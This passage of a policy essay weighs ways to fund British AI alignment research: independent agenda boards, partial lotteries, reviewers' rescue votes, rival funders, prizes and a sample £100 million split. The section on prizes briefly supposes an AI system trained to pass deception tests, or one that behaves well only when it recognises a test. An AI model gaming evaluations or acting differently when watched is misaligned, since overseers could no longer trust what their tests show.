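Someone still has to write the agenda for the rest of the money. An independent board could do this instead of the funder's staff, and publish its reasons along with any members' objections. British research policy lacks a ranking of priorities at a higher level too. *From investment to outcomes* (Chaytor and Gottlieb, 2026) quotes a complaint by the National Audit Office that departments' many objectives for UKRI "are not consolidated or ranked".

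American astronomers have ranked their field's big projects about once a decade since the 1960s, through committees of the National Academies, and the government's space and science agencies give the rankings great weight. The committee that reported in 2001 ranked the future James Webb Space Telescope first and estimated its cost at about $1 billion. The telescope cost about $10 billion, which left less money for other missions. So a committee can rank a field's priorities clearly and still badly misjudge their costs.

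Astronomers also broadly agree on what makes a good telescope, but alignment researchers have no comparable agreement, so a consensus report would hide the disagreements a minister most needs to know about. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is a better model in this respect. Its nine members vote on interest rates, and the Bank publishes each member's vote. If six members of an alignment board favoured experiments and three favoured proofs, the board could publish both cases and say what evidence would change each side's mind. It could also guarantee some money to any approach with at least three votes.

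The main weakness is that whoever appoints the board largely determines the agenda. Ministers could limit their influence by appointing only the chair and letting several scientific societies fill the other seats. Board members would have colleagues and former students among the applicants, so a fund would need to bar members from applying under the agenda they set and publish who withdrew from which discussion. The board would have to revise its agenda every year, because a ten-year plan for AI would soon be useless.

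### Draw lots among the good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began using one for its small grants in 2022. Its Fellows judge whether each application meets a quality threshold, and about 60 per cent of applicants pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If the usual 60 per cent passed, each application in the draw had about a one-in-three chance of an award.

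The lottery attracted about 70 per cent more applicants, with numbers rising from around 600 to over 1,100 a round. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated the increase at about 500 people a year. Emond works for the Academy. The share of awards going to Asian and British Asian researchers rose from 11 to 17 per cent.

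This popularity partly defeats one of the Academy's aims, to reduce the work of assessment. Fellows no longer have to rank the good applications, but they have far more to read. But rejected applicants seem to accept the result more readily, the Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025).

Nobody yet knows whether the lottery produces better research, and the Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out. The grants are also worth at most £10,000, about 1/45 of the average Alignment Project grant. Austria's 1000 Ideas scheme, which also uses a lottery, offers limited evidence. Vingre and colleagues found that under the lottery an applicant's past citations mattered less and signs of novelty mattered more. Yet about half of the unsuccessful applicants associated the draw with a higher risk of funding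 poor projects.

Reviewers are worst at ranking the top applications, and a lottery could choose among these instead. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who had helped to reanalyse the NIH's scores, argued in *Research Funding* that a draw would spare reviewers an impossible task. Casadevall and Fang (2016) later wrote in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* that the main obstacle was political, since agencies are reluctant to admit that reviewers cannot rank reliably. A minister might find it especially awkward to tell Parliament that chance had picked the country's AI safety projects. But a draw has the advantage that neither a minister nor an AI company can lobby for a particular result.

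A draw can also leave a whole topic without money. If three proposals on one topic each have a one-in-three chance of being funded, the probability that none is funded is about (2/3)³, or 30 per cent. The funder can hold a separate draw for each topic, but then someone has to define the topics, which is a strategic decision.

The threshold causes another problem, because a proposal just below it has no chance and one just above it has the same chance as the best in the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Changing one review by one point could change an applicant's probability of success by more than 0.3. They propose making the probability rise steadily with the score. In their example, a funder has four proposals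 and two grants, and uses this rule:

probability of a grant = 2 × score − 0.6, but never below 0 or above 1

A proposal with a score of 0.4 then has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and one with 0.7 has an 80 per cent chance. Anything at 0.3 or below has no chance, and anything at 0.8 or above is certain to win. The funder adjusts the number it subtracts until the probabilities add up to the number of grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that in ordinary lotteries a proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. This method also reduces that risk.

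Some funders hold a lottery before peer review. A German foundation for university teaching received 6,033 short expressions of interest in 2024, drew 500 at random, and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. It funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary peer review. Applicants were almost evenly split over which process they preferred.

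That saving would appeal to Chris McDonald, the British science minister, who has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", according to Salmon. But the German draw eliminated about eleven of every twelve ideas before any expert had read them. Where only two or three teams can do a piece of work, as in parts of alignment, a draw could easily eliminate them all.

### Let one reviewer rescue a proposal

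The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity that funds science, has let reviewers overrule their colleagues since 2017. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, each panel member has one "decisive vote" to cast for an anonymous proposal she thinks deserves the highest priority. The foundation then checks the applicant's expertise, and its board makes the final decision.

American officials call this a golden ticket. A White House report recommended it in 2026, and one NSF directorate is already piloting it, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*.

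A rescue vote could help an unpopular school of thought in alignment. Larger panels are normally worse for a minority view, but with rescue votes they are better because they are more likely to include a supporter. If 30 per cent of qualified reviewers favour an approach, the chance that a panel of nine contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 per cent. That reviewer would still have to prefer a proposal using the approach to every other proposal she could rescue.

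The reviewer also has to use her vote well. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions of the vote. Reviewers who vote before hearing their colleagues' opinions may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who vote afterwards can avoid that, but may not dare to back an idea once they learn that everyone else dislikes it.

Wang's study of rejected conference papers suggests that lone supporters do not spot better research. Their favourites ranked 7.75 percentile points lower for citations than the papers with the highest average scores. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The two groups were cited almost equally. Sixty-two per cent of the rejected papers had at least one such reviewer.

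Wang's comparison used scores because the conference has no rescue votes. A reviewer with only one such vote might draw on knowledge that her score doesn't reflect. Average citations are also a poor measure of the rare breakthroughs that rescue votes are meant to save. Feliciani expects that measuring the effect of these votes will take many years, because so few projects owe their funding to one.

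A fund for alignment should therefore adopt rescue votes to support minority theories, not to improve the average project. It would need strict rules, because a single reviewer with shares in an AI company could otherwise fund a project that suited the company. The fund could require reviewers who cast rescue votes to publish their reasons and declare their interests.

### Keep rival funders apart

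All these designs can operate inside one organisation, whose leaders may share a mistaken theory. Several funders with different theories would be safer. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, CIFAR in Canada backed a programme on them led by Geoffrey Hinton. Today's AI systems grew out of that line of work. One success doesn't show that unfashionable programmes usually succeed, but if there had been only one funder, it might not have backed Hinton's.

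Suppose each of three funders has a 30 per cent chance of backing the right approach. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. If all three take advice from the same people, that chance stays near 30 per cent. The drawback of having three funders is that the one that is right will have only a third of the money.

Britain already has AISI, UKRI and ARIA, but UKRI and ARIA both backed the Alignment Project, so some of their money went to projects chosen under AISI's agenda. Private money has added less variety than its size suggests. The field's largest charitable grant went to Resolution, whose founders include people who had run AISI's fund. To keep funders separate, the government would have to insist on different advisers and reviewers and tolerate some duplication. Applicants rejected by one funder should be free to try another.

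### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays whoever solves a problem, and an advance purchase commitment promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. In both cases the sponsor chooses the goal without having to choose a team. The same White House report recommended testing prizes, according to AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science*. The best-known purchase commitment dates from 2009, when donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The donors could specify what the vaccine had to do, and clinical trials could show whether it did.

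Nobody can yet write such a specification for alignment. A sponsor might offer £10 million for an AI system that deceives no one in 10,000 test conversations. But a contestant could train a system to pass that kind of test, or produce one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The sponsor also mainly wants to know about future systems more capable than any the contestants can enter.

Mathematics is a partial exception. A sponsor could offer £500,000 for a proof or disproof of one of the open problems about debate, and a computer could check the answer. But even a correct proof would not show whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems, and whoever chose the problem would already have made the strategic decision.

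### One way to divide £100 million

Imagine that a British government commits £100 million to alignment research over five years. It could combine the designs like this:

| Part | Budget | Who sets the subject | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated problems | £30m | The minister, who names up to three problems and no methods | A panel with no members from AISI or AI companies |
| Published agenda | £25m | An independent board of nine | UKRI's reviewers and panels |
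| Applicant-led ideas | £20m | Applicants | Different reviewers set a threshold and have one rescue vote each; a draw decides the rest |
| Rival theories | £15m | Two outside organisations, selected in an open competition | The same two organisations |
| Reserve for new developments | £5m | The board, once a year | The body that receives the money |
| Prizes for proofs | £2m | The board | Proof-checking software |
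| Evaluation | £3m | The minister and the board, at the start | Evaluators with no grants from the fund |

At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 per project, the first two parts would pay for about 120 projects. Grants of £200,000 in the applicant-led part would add another 100. If the board backed the wrong theory, £65 million would still go to projects that did not depend on its judgement.

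The exact shares are debatable. A government that trusted its specialists more would give the agenda more than £25 million, and one that thought the whole field was taking the wrong approach would give more to applicants and rival organisations. The stated problems get the largest share because the public is paying and its representatives should be able to say what worries them.

Now suppose a new minister arrives halfway through, when the fund has promised £50 million to projects and has £50 million left. The minister wants £10 million back and thinks mathematical proofs are a waste of money.

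| Change the minister might want | Would the rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Take back £10m | Yes, from money not yet promised, and by the same percentage in every part |
| Replace one of the stated problems | Yes, for future calls |
| Remove proofs from the board's agenda | Only through an order that Parliament approves |
| Move the applicant-led money to the stated problems | No |
| Cancel a grant or choose a winner | No |
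| Stop a project that threatens national security | Yes, after telling a parliamentary committee |

The equal percentage matters most. Each part would lose a fifth of its remaining money, so the minister could save £10 million but could not use the cut to close down a theory he disliked.

The force of these rules would depend on the document that contained them, and neither section 103 nor a published agreement like ARIA's would stop a minister determined to override them. The government could pay the outside organisations in advance, as Canada did with CIFAR, though Treasury rules normally discourage departments from paying out money before it is needed. An Act of Parliament would bind ministers more firmly, at least until another Parliament changed it.

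### Who answers to the public?

Many people would object that a fund like this leaves public safety to people whom voters cannot remove. If an AI system caused a disaster after the board had spent five years funding work on the wrong theory, the minister would tell the Commons that the agenda was the board's responsibility. Voters would not accept that answer about flood defences, and there seems to be little reason for them to accept it about AI.

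The best reply is that ministers do not answer for the agenda now, since AISI's staff write it. Under the hypothetical scheme, the minister would answer for the total, the stated problems and the choice of chair. The chair would answer for the agenda before a committee of MPs, who would have the dissenting members' objections and could ask why the majority rejected them. MPs would learn more from questioning the chair than from hearing a minister repeat a specialist's briefing.

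Britain already runs monetary policy in a similar way. The Chancellor sets the inflation target, the Bank of England's committee chooses the interest rate, and the Governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can overrule the committee, but it needs Parliament's approval to keep doing so.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody can publish a measure of alignment like the monthly inflation figure. The board could partly make up for this by making dated predictions, for example that a method should catch a certain kind of deception in the newest models by 2029. MPs could later check whether it did.

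The fund would also support only research that may take years to produce results. AISI would stay under ministers' control, with a separate budget, and keep testing new models. If its staff found a dangerous ability in a model, ministers could act that day without asking the board.
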